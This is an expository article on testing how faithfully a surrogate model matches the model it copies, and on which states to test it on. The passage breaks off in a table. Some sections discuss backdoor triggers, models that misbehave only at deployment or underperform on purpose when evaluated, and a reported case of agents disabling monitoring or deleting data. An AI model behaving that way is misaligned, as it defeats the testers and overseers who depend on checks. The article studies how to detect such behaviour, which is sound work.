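# Checking a Surrogate Against the Model It Stands For: Which States to Test On

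## Surrogates, states and agreement

In machine learning, a surrogate is a simpler model built to copy the behaviour of a more complex one. Much of the literature calls the complex model the teacher and the surrogate the student. People use surrogates because large neural networks are hard to interpret, hard to prove anything about and expensive to run. An engineer who cannot verify a network may be able to verify a small copy of it and use the result to draw conclusions about the original. Those conclusions hold only where the two models behave alike, and nobody can compare them on every possible input, so somebody has to choose which inputs to test. The choice matters a good deal when the concern is deception or other misbehaviour that a model shows only in unusual situations, because a surrogate could match the model almost everywhere and still differ from it in those situations.

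### What a surrogate looks like

The oldest kind of surrogate still in common use is the decision tree, a flowchart of questions about the input in which every path ends in an answer. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* gave an early method, TREPAN, in the mid-1990s. TREPAN makes up inputs, records how the network classifies them and grows the tree from the results. Because it can query the network without limit, it can collect more examples wherever the tree still fits badly. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method for extracting trees from game-playing networks. Such a tree might test whether the ball is to the left of the paddle and, if so, output "move left". Standard tools can check claims about a tree, such as that it never loses, that would be very slow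 or infeasible to check on the network.

A small language model distilled from a large one is also a surrogate. It is hardly easier to interpret than the original, but it is cheaper. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies routinely distill their own models to get cheaper versions for customers, according to Anthropic's notice *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Hinton, Vinyals and Dean describe the usual method in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). The builder picks a collection of inputs (the transfer set), runs the large model on each, records the probabilities it gives to the possible answers, and trains the small model to reproduce them. Raising a setting called the temperature flattens the probabilities, so that the small model also learns which other answers came close. A builder who can see only the large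 model's text can train on that instead.

The third example leaves most of the original model in place. Each layer of a language model typically has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute for the MLPs called a "cross-layer transcoder". Only a few of its units are active at a time, and they often correspond to concepts that a person can name. Each unit reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The researchers replaced the MLPs with the transcoder, left the attention parts unchanged, and studied the resulting "replacement model" as a proxy for the original.

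*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations of AI systems, distinguishes surrogates that reconstruct a model's overall decision logic from local ones that describe it only near particular inputs. A local surrogate isn't meant to describe the model on distant inputs, so a fair test of it uses only nearby ones.

### States, policies and rollouts

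A state is whatever a system acts on at one step. Bastani and colleagues use a toy version of the video game Pong, in which the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the court to keep a bouncing ball in play. The state is five numbers: the ball's horizontal and vertical position, its horizontal and vertical velocity, and the paddle's position. The possible actions are left, right and stay. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) defines a language model's state as the prompt together with the response so far, and its action as the next token (a word or piece of a word). The state of an agent that uses tools also includes what the tools returned and any memory visible to the model.

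A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, or a probability for every action. The Pong network is one policy and the tree is another. When a policy runs and its own actions help to determine what comes next, the resulting sequence of states and actions is a rollout. Over many rollouts some states turn up often and others rarely or never, and these frequencies make up the state distribution that the policy induces. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, define it by averaging over the steps of a run. If d_t(s) is the probability that the system is in state s at step t, given that the policy chose every earlier action, then over T steps

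d(s) = [d_1(s) + d_2(s) + … + d_T(s)] / T.

Each term depends on the one before. To get the probability of state s at step t, we multiply the probability of each possible state one step earlier by the chance that the policy's action there leads to s, then add up the results. A different action in a single early state can therefore change all the later terms.

In Pong, a single differing move can send the network and the tree into different states. Suppose the ball is coming down on the left, and in the same state the network moves left while the tree stays put. The ball follows the same path in both games for a while, but the paddle's position is part of the state, so the two games are in different states from the next step on. When the ball reaches the bottom, the network's paddle returns it, and that game may run on through thousands of further states. In the tree's game, the ball goes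 past the paddle and play ends.

Language models diverge in the same way. Song and Zheng describe a student model that makes a wrong step halfway through a mathematical solution. Every later state contains the wrong step, and the teacher's own solution doesn't show how to continue from there. Something similar happens inside a replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues trained their transcoder on activations (the numbers passing between layers) from the original model, but when it replaces the MLPs, it receives activations that its own earlier errors have altered.

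An image classifier's answer to one picture does not affect which picture comes next, so it avoids this problem, although its tester still has to choose the pictures. Testing a system that acts in sequence also has a practical difficulty. Ross and colleagues note that nobody can calculate the distribution of states a policy induces when it is unknown how the environment works. The only way to sample from that distribution is to run the policy.

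### Agreement depends on where the states come from

To measure agreement, a tester draws states from some probability distribution, gives each one to both systems and counts how often the outputs match. The distribution is the query distribution. Agreement (many papers call it fidelity) is the probability that the outputs match on a state from that distribution:

agreement under q = P[model(s) = surrogate(s)], with s drawn from q.

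The disagreement rate is one minus this probability. Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity as the percentage of test examples that the tree and the network classified the same way. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) uses the same idea and calls it top-1 agreement, meaning that the two systems' most probable answers coincide. Both measures estimate the probability above, where q is whatever process produced the test set.

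Agreement is different from accuracy. A surrogate that gives the right answer where the model gives a wrong one is more accurate, but it is a worse copy of the model. This makes it less useful for finding the model's faults.

Suppose an engineer extracts a tree from a Pong-playing network, but the tree is missing one branch. It matches the network except when the ball is more than three units to the left of the paddle's centre, where the network moves the paddle left and the tree keeps it still. The engineer tests the tree against the network on two sets of states. The first comes from the network's own games, in which the paddle is nearly always close to the ball. The second places the ball and paddle at random across the court. On a court 30 units wide, random placement puts them more than three units apart about 81% of the time, rounded here to 80% and split evenly between left and right.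 The figures for the network's own games are invented.

| Position of the ball | Outputs match? | Share of states in the network's games | Share of states under random placement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the paddle | Yes | 98% | 20% |
| Far to the right | Yes | 1% | 40% |
| Far to the left | No | 1% | 40% |
| **Agreement** | | **99%** | **60%** |

Both figures are correct, and the two systems did not change between the tests. The disagreement rate rose from 1% to 40% because the states with the fault became forty times as common. A tester who drew only states with the ball close by would report 100%, and one who drew only states with the ball far to the left would report 0%. Mixing the two kinds of state can produce any figure in between, so a percentage of agreement means very little unless the reader knows where the states came from.

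If the tree played the games, agreement would be different again, and probably below 99%. When the ball is far to the left, the network moves the paddle toward it but the tree leaves the paddle still, so those states last longer in the tree's games. How far below 99% agreement falls depends on how the ball moves and how soon the games end.

A query distribution can contain just one state. Ameisen and colleagues build a "local" replacement model for a single fixed prompt. The model keeps the original's attention patterns fixed and adds back the transcoder's errors on that prompt, so its outputs there match the original's exactly. The researchers caution that this does not guarantee the same mechanism, and they compare the model to an approximation of a curve at one point, which becomes less accurate away from that point.

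Counting matches also ignores how confident each system is. If the model gives two candidate tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the surrogate gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the top choices match although the probabilities are far apart. The usual measure of this difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It multiplies the model's probability for each possible output by the logarithm of the ratio between the model's probability and the surrogate's, then sums the results. The sum is zero when the two distributions are identical, and about 0.31 in this example, using natural logarithms. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a study that relies on replacement models, uses both the fraction of prompts on which the top token matches and the KL divergence averaged across prompts. The average still depends on the choice of query distribution. Song and Zheng make this point about training,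 where averaging the same divergence over text the teacher wrote gives a different objective from averaging it over text the student wrote.

### Four sources of test states

The model's rollouts are usually the easiest source of test states, since logs of them may already exist. The tester gives each recorded state to the surrogate and compares its output with what the model did. This measures how closely the surrogate matches the model in the states the model reaches.

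To test on the surrogate's rollouts, the tester puts the surrogate in control and queries the model at each state along the way to see what it would have done. This requires live access to the model, not just logs. The result is most relevant to a surrogate that will run in the model's place, because the test uses the states that the surrogate will reach.

Unfamiliar inputs are unlike those the builders used to make the surrogate. A surrogate can give the right outputs on familiar data for the wrong reasons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) raises this concern about transcoders, which may rely on shortcuts or memorised features that fail once the data change. It describes one remedy, which is to train the transcoder to match the original model's derivatives as well as its outputs, so that the two respond similarly to small changes in the input.

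The tester can also search for states on which the outputs differ. For image classifiers, *Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (2023) calls what such a search finds an "adversarial disagreement example", meaning an image on which teacher and student agree until a perturbation makes their predictions differ. One such image proves that the two models can disagree, but it doesn't show how often they do, because the search selected it for the disagreement.

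These sources overlap in practice. Most random placements in Pong differ from the positions used to build a tree from the network's games, but the network does reach some of these placements in play.

### Behaviour that appears only under rare conditions

In the Pong example the fault lay in the tree, and a few thousand states from the network's own games would have been enough to expose it. Hidden misbehaviour in the model is harder to find. Researchers who study it often plant it on purpose as a backdoor, a behaviour trained to appear only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a small example in which a model learns to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Some training examples begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:",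 and on those the model learns to give whatever answer the user suggested. After training, it says Lima unless the user types the phrase and suggests a different answer. Its behaviour without the phrase doesn't reveal what the trigger is, or even that one exists.

A model can acquire such behaviour without anyone planting it deliberately. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes backdoor-like misbehaviour that a model picks up incidentally from its training data. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, list other routes, including fine-tuning by third parties, distillation, and reinforcement learning against imperfect rewards. The trigger can be a phrase, a political topic on which the model censors itself, or signs of an evaluation in which it deliberately underperforms.

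A surrogate's training data is unlikely to include the trigger for a hidden behaviour, so the surrogate will probably not learn that behaviour. Haselhorst and colleagues use this to detect hidden behaviour. They train a second model to reproduce a suspect model's internal activations on ordinary prompts, expecting it to learn the ordinary computation and miss the hidden one, and then look for prompts on which the two models differ. The same difference is a hazard for anyone who plans to trust a surrogate, because the surrogate would pass an inspection that the model ought to fail.

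A test on ordinary states will not reveal the gap. Let R be the set of states that contain the trigger, and suppose a clean model matches the backdoored one outside R but behaves well inside it. Any surrogate agrees equally with both models outside R, so its two agreement scores can differ by at most the probability of R under the query distribution. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, the difference is at most 0.0001 percentage points. A random sample of 10,000 prompts has a 99% chance of containing no triggered prompt, in which case the two measured scores would be identical.

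Drawing more prompts from the same distribution helps only if R has nonzero probability under it. Haselhorst and colleagues mention models that behave well throughout training and defect only at deployment, and models that comply only while they classify their situation as training. If evidence that no test is going on triggers the behaviour, and all of a tester's prompts look like tests, then R has probability zero under the tester's distribution.

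## Deciding what the surrogate is to be trusted for and how to score agreement

Whether a blind spot of this kind matters depends on what the surrogate is for. A company that wants a cheap copy of its customer-service model may not care how the original behaves on prompts that no customer sends, but an auditor who suspects the original of hiding something cares about those prompts most of all. It therefore makes sense to settle the surrogate's purpose before choosing the test states.

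*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) studies model theft, in which an attacker queries somebody else's model and builds a copy from the answers. The paper defines fidelity relative to a target distribution, which it chooses to suit the attacker's purpose. An attacker who wants a copy with the same mistakes as the original would use ordinary data. One who plans to craft images that fool the original would use slightly altered data, because the copy's mistakes have to match the original's on such data.

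### Four claims and the states they call for

| Claim | States to test on | What the test has to show |
|---|---|---|
| The surrogate can replace the model in operation | Those the surrogate reaches when it runs by itself | Few disagreements, especially costly ones |
| The surrogate predicts what the deployed model will do | Those the model reaches in deployment | Few disagreements |
| A property proved of the surrogate also holds of the model | Every state the proof covers | A limit on the disagreement in all of them |
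| The model has no hidden behaviour | Those that would trigger the behaviour, which the tester does not know | No disagreement there |

When a surrogate replaces the model, some disagreements matter more than others, and some methods weight each one by its consequences. If the surrogate only has to predict the model's next action, the model stays in control, so the states the model reaches are the right ones to test on. Forecasting a whole game or conversation means running the surrogate for many steps without correction, so the states the surrogate reaches also matter.

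The claim that a model has no hidden behaviour is the hardest to test. Since an inspector doesn't know which inputs would trigger such behaviour, finding none in the surrogate is reassuring only if the surrogate agrees with the model on every possible input, which Jagielski and colleagues call functional equivalence.

They also show how hard that is to establish. They construct small networks that output zero on almost all inputs. If each input feature can take 256 values, as an 8-bit pixel can, a network two layers deep and twelve units wide can confine its non-zero outputs to about one input in 4.3 billion. In the worst case, someone who can only query the network needs roughly that many queries to find them. Even with the weights of both networks, deciding whether they are equivalent is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. A backdoor with a very specific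 trigger looks a lot like this worst case, so these results may matter for backdoors even though worst-case results often matter little in practice.

### Carrying a result from one distribution to another

Testers often cannot sample states from the distribution their claim is about. The surrogate may not be deployed yet, or the only logs may come from last year's users. Two inequalities limit how much the disagreement rate can differ between the distribution they test on and the one their claim is about.

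Call the tested distribution q and the distribution of interest p, and let B be the set of states on which the two systems give different outputs. The disagreement rate under q, written D_q, is the total probability that q gives to B, and D_p is the same thing for p. Now divide and multiply each term of D_p by q(s). With every sum running over the states in B,

D_p = Σ p(s) = Σ [p(s)/q(s)] × q(s) ≤ C × Σ q(s) = C × D_q.

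Here C is the coverage ratio, the largest value of p(s)/q(s) over all states. The derivation requires q to give nonzero probability to every state that p can produce. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) makes the same assumption and weights each tested example by the ratio. *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint* (2024) describes a limit on the ratio as a common assumption in sensitivity analysis.

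Suppose a surrogate and a model disagree on 0.1% of logged prompts, and no prompt is more than 50 times as common in the new setting as in the logs. They then disagree on at most 50 × 0.1% = 5% of prompts in the new setting. The rate reaches 5% only if every prompt they disagree on is 50 times as common there as in the logs.

The disagreement rate can reach the bound. In the Pong example, the tree lacked a branch for balls far to the left, and those states made up 1% of the network's games and 40% of random placements. The coverage ratio is 40, so the inequality allows a disagreement rate of up to 40%, which is the true rate. The bound is useless in the other direction. A tester who measured 40% under random placement and wanted the rate in the network's games would get a ratio of 98/20 = 4.9 and a limit of 196%, although the true rate is 1%.

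The second inequality adds an allowance where the first one multiplies. Total variation distance, TV(p, q), is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any one set of states. It also equals half the sum of |p(s) − q(s)| over all states. Since B is one such set,

|D_p − D_q| ≤ TV(p, q).

For the two Pong distributions, the distance is (0.78 + 0.39 + 0.39)/2 = 0.78, so a tester who measured 1% disagreement could conclude only that the disagreement rate under random placement is at most 79%. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) discusses bounds of this type and why they tend to be loose and hard to estimate from samples. This is partly because total variation takes in every possible set of states, including sets on which the two systems would never disagree. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) describes a related but tighter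 measure, which counts only the disagreements that some pair of models from a chosen class could produce. This helps if the class contains only small trees, but much less if it contains large neural networks, which can disagree almost anywhere.

Total variation has the advantage of staying finite when the new setting contains states the tester never drew, whereas the coverage ratio becomes infinite. But the bound adds the full distance to the measured disagreement, however small that disagreement is. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (2024) estimates a distance of about 0.129 between the conditions used to calibrate a safety check and the conditions in which it runs. At that distance, a measured disagreement of 0.1% allows up to 13% disagreement in the new setting, and a perfect score still allows 12.9%. Such a bound is too loose to help with misbehaviour that might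 occur once in a million prompts.

### States the test never samples

Let U be the set of states to which q gives no probability. Changing the model's behaviour in U doesn't change D_q, so we can't infer anything about the model's behaviour in U from D_q, even when D_q is zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly argues that two learning problems can match on everything a learner observes but require different answers in a region it never observes, so no method that uses only the observed data can guarantee low error on both.

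The honest way to handle U is to count all of it as possible disagreement:

D_p ≤ p(U) + C × D_q,

where C is now the largest ratio outside U. If 2% of operation falls in states the test could not have produced, the 5% from the earlier example becomes 7%. An attacker who knows a trigger in U can use it in every prompt. That makes p(U) equal to 100%, and the bound is empty.

The tester doesn't know U or C and has to estimate them, often by training a second network to predict the ratio p(s)/q(s). *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* separates the resulting error into two parts, one from errors in the ratio and one from the finite sample. More samples from q reduce the second part, but they help little with a trigger that the samples don't contain, since the ratio there is a guess. D_q is also an estimate, so the true disagreement rate may be slightly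 above zero even when the test finds no disagreements.

### Why a proof about the surrogate does not cover the model

Bastani and colleagues proved properties of their Pong trees. Those proofs are enough if the tree plays the game, but applying them to the network requires a further argument.

Suppose a verification tool proves that the tree has some property of single actions in every state, such as "never move away from the ball when it is about to land". The network can violate this property only in a state where it disagrees with the tree, so the probability of a violation under q is at most D_q. The proof therefore covers every state for the tree, but only most states drawn from q for the network. With a disagreement rate of 0.1%, the network might break the rule in up to one in a thousand of those states, and the proof doesn't limit which ones, so they could be exactly the states the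 rule was written for.

Properties of whole games carry over less reliably from the tree to the network, because a single different move can change everything after it. If both start the same game and the tree's game goes well, the network's can go wrong only after a step where they disagree. If they disagree on average in a fraction ε of the states along the tree's games, the chance that they disagree at least once in a game of T steps is at most T × ε. For ε = 0.1% and T = 200, that bound is 20%.

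To extend a claim about every state from the surrogate to the model, an engineer needs a limit on their disagreement that also holds in every state. For example, if a steering controller's surrogate always outputs an angle at least two degrees inside the safe range, and the model's angle never differs from the surrogate's by more than two degrees, then the model's angle is always safe too. Finding such a limit means searching the model's whole input space, which is usually what the engineer was using the surrogate to avoid.

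Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, accept a limit that holds with a stated probability. Their original controllers steer simple physical systems from camera images, and existing verification tools can't handle inputs of thousands of pixels. So they distill each controller into small networks that read the physical state directly, such as a pendulum's angle and angular velocity. A verification tool then computes a region containing every state the system can reach under a small network's control.

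Next they measure how far that region has to grow to cover the original controller's runs. They run both controllers from the same random state and record the largest distance between the two runs at any moment. They repeat this 60 times in each part of the starting region and take the third-largest distance. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, then gives a probability of at least 95% that two runs from a new random start will stay within that distance of each other. They widen the computed region by this amount and call a starting area safe if the widened region still ends inside the goal.

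On three standard control tasks, using several small networks for each, this method certified between 72% and 79% of the areas that were safe in simulation. Between 97.9% and 100% of the areas it certified were safe. On the pendulum, a single small network certified 47% of the safe areas, compared with 79% for four networks, because one network could not copy the original closely everywhere.

So a property proved for the surrogate can carry over to the model, but only with some probability. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that sampling from a fixed distribution "downgrades the exhaustive guarantees of formal verification". They drew starting states uniformly, and the 5% chance of failure applies to that distribution. If some starting states were ten times as common in real use, the coverage ratio would allow a failure rate of up to 50%.

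A surrogate trained on simulated data can also be wrong because the simulator differs from the real system. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (2024) and *PCA-DDReach* (2025) both train a network to predict simulated runs, verify that network, and then allow for its errors. *PCA-DDReach* uses total variation to measure how much the errors change when the real system replaces the simulator.

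### Models that disagree with themselves

Most language models pick their words at random according to the probabilities they compute, so two runs on the same prompt can differ, whereas everything so far assumes one output per state. A surrogate scored against one recorded run loses marks whenever that run was unusual.

A fairer comparison includes the model's re-sampling level, which is how often a second run of the model agrees with the first. This level is a reference point rather than an upper limit, because a surrogate can score above it. If a model answers "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4, two runs agree with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. A surrogate that always says "yes" agrees with a run with probability 0.6, even though it never reproduces the "no" answers.

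In *Staged Semantic Distillation*, Niu, Shen and colleagues (2026) use this reference in a study of a simulated stock market, with data they recorded in November 2026. In the simulator, 200 agents run by a language model trade ten Chinese industry indices. Each day an agent reads news and market indicators and writes an analysis. Then, in each of five rounds, it writes a rationale and decides to buy or sell. One run of 102 trading days takes 203,100 calls to the language model. The researchers trained a small network on the record of one run. This surrogate passes lists of numbers from stage to stage instead of writing text, and makes a decision in a fraction of a millisecond.

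They scored the surrogate by balanced accuracy, which averages the percentage of the model's buys that the surrogate matches and the percentage of its sells that the surrogate matches. A surrogate that always predicts "buy" matches 100% of the buys and 0% of the sells, so it scores 50% however often the model buys.

The re-sampling level comes from running the language model 20 more times on each of 1,998 first-round decisions from ten held-out days. The new decisions matched the recorded ones at a level of 0.937 when the model was given the analysis from the original run, and 0.786 when it had to write a new analysis first. The surrogate was tested under the same two conditions, and in two further tests over all five rounds. In one, which was teacher-forced, it received the model's recorded history at every step, and in the other it worked from its own earlier outputs within the day.

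| Decisions tested | What the surrogate worked from | Surrogate | Model's re-sampling level |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | The model's recorded analysis | 0.910 | 0.937 |
| First round | Its own analysis | 0.725 | 0.786 |
| All five rounds | The model's recorded history | 0.835 | Not measured |
| All five rounds | Its own history | 0.778 | Not measured |

0.835 can't be compared directly with 0.937, or 0.778 with 0.786, because the re-sampling levels apply only to first-round decisions, and nobody re-ran the model on later rounds. In the first round, the surrogate reached 97.1% of the re-sampling level with the model's analysis and 92.3% with its own analysis.

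Those percentages overstate how well the surrogate matches the model. A surrogate that always buys would score 0.5, which is 53.4% and 63.6% on the same scale. Subtracting 0.5 from both the surrogate's score and the re-sampling level before dividing gives about 94% and 79%. By this measure, the surrogate with its own analysis lost about a fifth of the model's run-to-run agreement above 0.5.

The full-window tests show why the source of the history matters. During training, Niu and colleagues often replaced the recorded history with the surrogate's own outputs, to train it to work from them. When they left this step out, the teacher-forced score fell by about two points, from 0.835 to 0.814. The score on the surrogate's own history fell by almost six, from 0.778 to 0.719, so testing with teacher forcing alone would have missed most of the damage.

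Agreement on buying and selling also doesn't measure how much the agents trade. When the surrogate ran the market for all 102 days, it traded 2,322 lots per index per day, against 13,484 for the language model. Its balanced accuracy would badly mislead someone using it to study market liquidity.

A re-sampling level can go out of date, too. The language model's provider doesn't let users stay on one version, so the model might have changed between the original run and the repeats. The researchers repeated 128 of the cases four days later and found shifts of less than half a point. In a longer study, a tester would have to keep repeating this check.

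### Agreement on answers and agreement on reasons

Two systems can give the same answer based on different parts of the input. A small change to the input may then alter one system's answer but not the other's, so agreement on the original inputs is weak evidence of agreement on the changed ones.

Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, measured both kinds of agreement to find out whether researchers can learn about closed commercial models by studying open ones. They compared eleven existing models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. None was built as a surrogate for another, so a distilled surrogate might do better. Their main test used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each of 3,270 prompts, they recorded how strongly each model favoured "true" over "false", then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how much that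 preference changed.

To compare two models, the researchers used r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line function of the other's accounts for. Across all pairs of models, the median r² was 0.718 for the preferences and 0.451 for the effects of deleting sentences. Repeated measurements gave an r² of at least 0.913, so noise doesn't explain the lower median. When they deleted single words instead of sentences, the median fell to 0.168.

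Part of the gap comes from the way the questions divide. Capable models favour "true" on most questions whose answer is true and "false" on most of the others. Plotted against each other, two models' preferences form two clusters, and the distance between the clusters produces a high r² even if the models have little in common within each one. Deleting a sentence compares a model with itself on the same question, so this effect cancels. Chlenski and colleagues therefore split the questions by their correct answer:

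| Questions included | r² for preferences | r² for effects of deleting a sentence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| "True", both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| "False", both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

Within each answer the gap nearly disappears, and on questions that both models got right it reverses. The last two rows need some caution, because keeping only the questions that both models answered correctly narrows the range of preferences, which by itself tends to lower r². Still, much of the 0.718 reflects both models knowing the answers. The conference abstract of *Surrogate Fidelity* calls agreement on predictions "necessary but insufficient" for carrying over insights about how a model works. The evidence for "insufficient" is strong, but "necessary" is harder to reconcile with the rows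 where agreement on preferences was low and agreement on sentences was at its highest.

An average over prompts also hides which prompts the surrogate is good for. One study used the open model Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence in a prompt mattered most to GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where one sentence strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen picked the right sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance and 63% for a simple count of shared words. On the remaining prompts, it was right 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help tell the good cases from the bad ones.

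### What a single percentage hides

Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications with measures for evaluating explanations of AI systems, sorted the measures into 41 groups, and concluded that the field has no agreed protocol. For surrogates, fidelity is often reported as a single percentage.

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) follows this practice. Its formula averages over a set of states S without defining where S comes from, although the paper does say that the surrogates were trained on states from the original policy's games. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) fitted surrogates for Ms. Pac-Man to just 36 states, chosen because they lie on the border between two actions. Fidelity on such states would indicate very little about fidelity in ordinary play.

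The results in *ReShap* also show how poorly the percentage of matching actions can predict performance. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, a decision tree chose the same action as one of the original networks in 78.0% of states. A logistic regression, which picks actions from weighted sums of the inputs, did so in 73.0%. When the surrogates played the game, the tree earned 45.6% of the network's score and the logistic regression earned 198.4%. The logistic regression would therefore be a far better replacement for the network, despite its lower fidelity. Neither result is reassuring for someone trying to understand the network, because both scores are so far from the network's own that the surrogates are evidently playing differently.

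At the other extreme, one of the Ms. Pac-Man policies chose the same action in all 173,506 states of its recorded games. Any surrogate could match it perfectly, so Qian and colleagues rightly treat that comparison as uninformative.

Likewise, if a model deceives its user in one state out of a thousand, a surrogate that never deceives has a fidelity of 99.9%. Its balanced accuracy is only 50%, but to calculate that, the tester has to include deceptive states in the test set and recognise them as deceptive.

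## Testing on states the model itself reaches

To test on the model's own states, an engineer runs the model in the setting where people will use it, with the same kinds of input, tools and length limits, and saves each state along with the action the model took there. The surrogate then produces an output for each saved state, but these outputs are never carried out, so its mistakes don't affect which states it is tested on next.

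The log has to contain everything the model could see. For a coding agent, that means the files and the tools' output as well as the conversation, since the surrogate and the model can only be compared fairly on the same input. The engineer should also keep whole rollouts out of the surrogate's training data, not just single states. Consecutive frames of a Pong game are nearly identical, so a surrogate trained on every other frame would be tested on frames almost the same as those it was trained on.

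The steps within a game depend on one another, so 1,000 games of 200 steps don't provide 200,000 independent measurements. Error bars should therefore come from the variation between games. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that because of this dependence, longer rollouts don't necessarily teach a surrogate more either.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a large test of this type, although it compares two full-sized models. OpenAI took 54,218 recorded tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. It removed the last turn of each conversation and had both the new model, GPT-6 Astra, and an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, write a new one. Another language model simulated the tools. An automated monitor then checked for serious misbehaviour, such as disabling a monitoring system or deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged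 34 of Astra's turns (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%).

A surrogate that copied Astra on everything except those 34 turns would still agree with it on 99.94% of the tasks, so an engineer has to look at the disagreements one by one.

Testing on states the model itself reaches is the right test for a surrogate meant to predict what the deployed model will do next, because the coverage ratio is 1 and the measured disagreement rate needs no correction. A disagreement in a state the model reaches every hour counts for far more than one in a state it reaches once a year, as it should when forecasting the model's behaviour.

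But a model awaiting release has no deployment logs of its own to test on. The conversations in OpenAI's test came from several earlier models, so Astra was continuing from states that other models had reached. If Astra tends to lead long tasks into states that the earlier models didn't reach, replaying only the last turn won't reveal it.

### States the model never visits

If a model always picks the same action in the same state and the environment has no randomness, every game from a given start is identical. A thousand recorded games from that start contain no more distinct states than one game, so even perfect agreement between the surrogate and the model on those games covers only a single path.

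Randomness in the environment can lead a model into more varied states, but a skilled model still avoids most emergencies. The better it is at avoiding them, the less evidence its logs contain of how it would act in one. The Pong network in the earlier example let the ball get more than three units to its left in 1% of states, and the faulty tree disagreed with it only there. Suppose further training improves the network until it never lets the ball get that far away. Agreement on its own states rises from 99% to 100%, although the tree hasn't changed and still has no branch for those positions. Collecting more of the network's games won't reveal the fault.

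Random sampling of tokens makes a language model's rollouts more varied, but operators often lower the temperature to make the output more predictable. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001, halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. The least likely token's probability then falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 820,000, so the logs will contain almost no examples of how the model continues after that token. Another user can still put the model in that state by raising the temperature or, where the software allows it, by writing the first words of the response.

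One partial remedy is to let another policy make the first few moves and then hand control to the model. The model still chooses the remaining moves, but from positions it would not have reached by itself. Agreement on these rollouts should be reported separately from agreement on ordinary ones, because a combined number would describe neither normal use nor emergencies.

### How small errors grow when the surrogate runs alone

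High agreement on the model's states doesn't guarantee that a surrogate will stay close to the model when it acts by itself. Ross and colleagues give a limit on the damage, taken from an earlier paper by Ross and Bagnell. Suppose every step has a cost between 0 and 1, and the surrogate chooses a different action from the model in a fraction ε of the states that the model reaches. Then over T steps,

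expected cost of running the surrogate ≤ expected cost of running the model + T²ε.

One factor of T arises because the surrogate has up to T chances to disagree with the model, so the chance of at least one disagreement is, as before, at most T × ε. The other arises because a disagreement can lead the surrogate into states where nobody has trained or tested it. In the worst case, it then incurs the maximum loss on every remaining step, of which there are at most T. Multiplying T × ε by T gives T²ε.

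The cost can measure anything the engineer cares about. For example, a step can have a cost of 1 if the surrogate's action differs from the one the model would take in the same state, and 0 otherwise. The model's own cost is then zero, and the inequality bounds the expected number of disagreements.

A simple system shows how the error grows. Suppose the model outputs an alternating sequence, 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The surrogate outputs the opposite of the previous output, except that 1% of the time it slips and repeats it. In a teacher-forced test, where the surrogate is always given the model's previous output, it is wrong 1% of the time. When it runs on its own outputs, a single slip puts it out of phase with the model, and every later output is wrong until a second slip puts it back in phase.

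Let p_t be the chance that output t is wrong. The surrogate is wrong at step t if it was right before and slips, or was wrong before and doesn't slip:

p_t = (1 − p_{t−1}) × ε + p_{t−1} × (1 − ε).

Starting from p_0 = 0, this gives p_t = [1 − (1 − 2ε)^t] / 2. Adding up the first T terms gives the expected number of mistakes:

T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)] / (4ε) + 1/2.

Ross and colleagues quote this formula from Kääriäinen (2006), who used it to show that the quadratic growth actually occurs. For ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the last term in the square brackets is 0.98^101, or about 0.13, and the total is 50 − 21.75 + 0.5, or about 28.7 mistakes. By the hundredth step, the surrogate is wrong 43% of the time.

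| Steps | Expected mistakes with the model's history | Expected mistakes with the surrogate's own history | Limit T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
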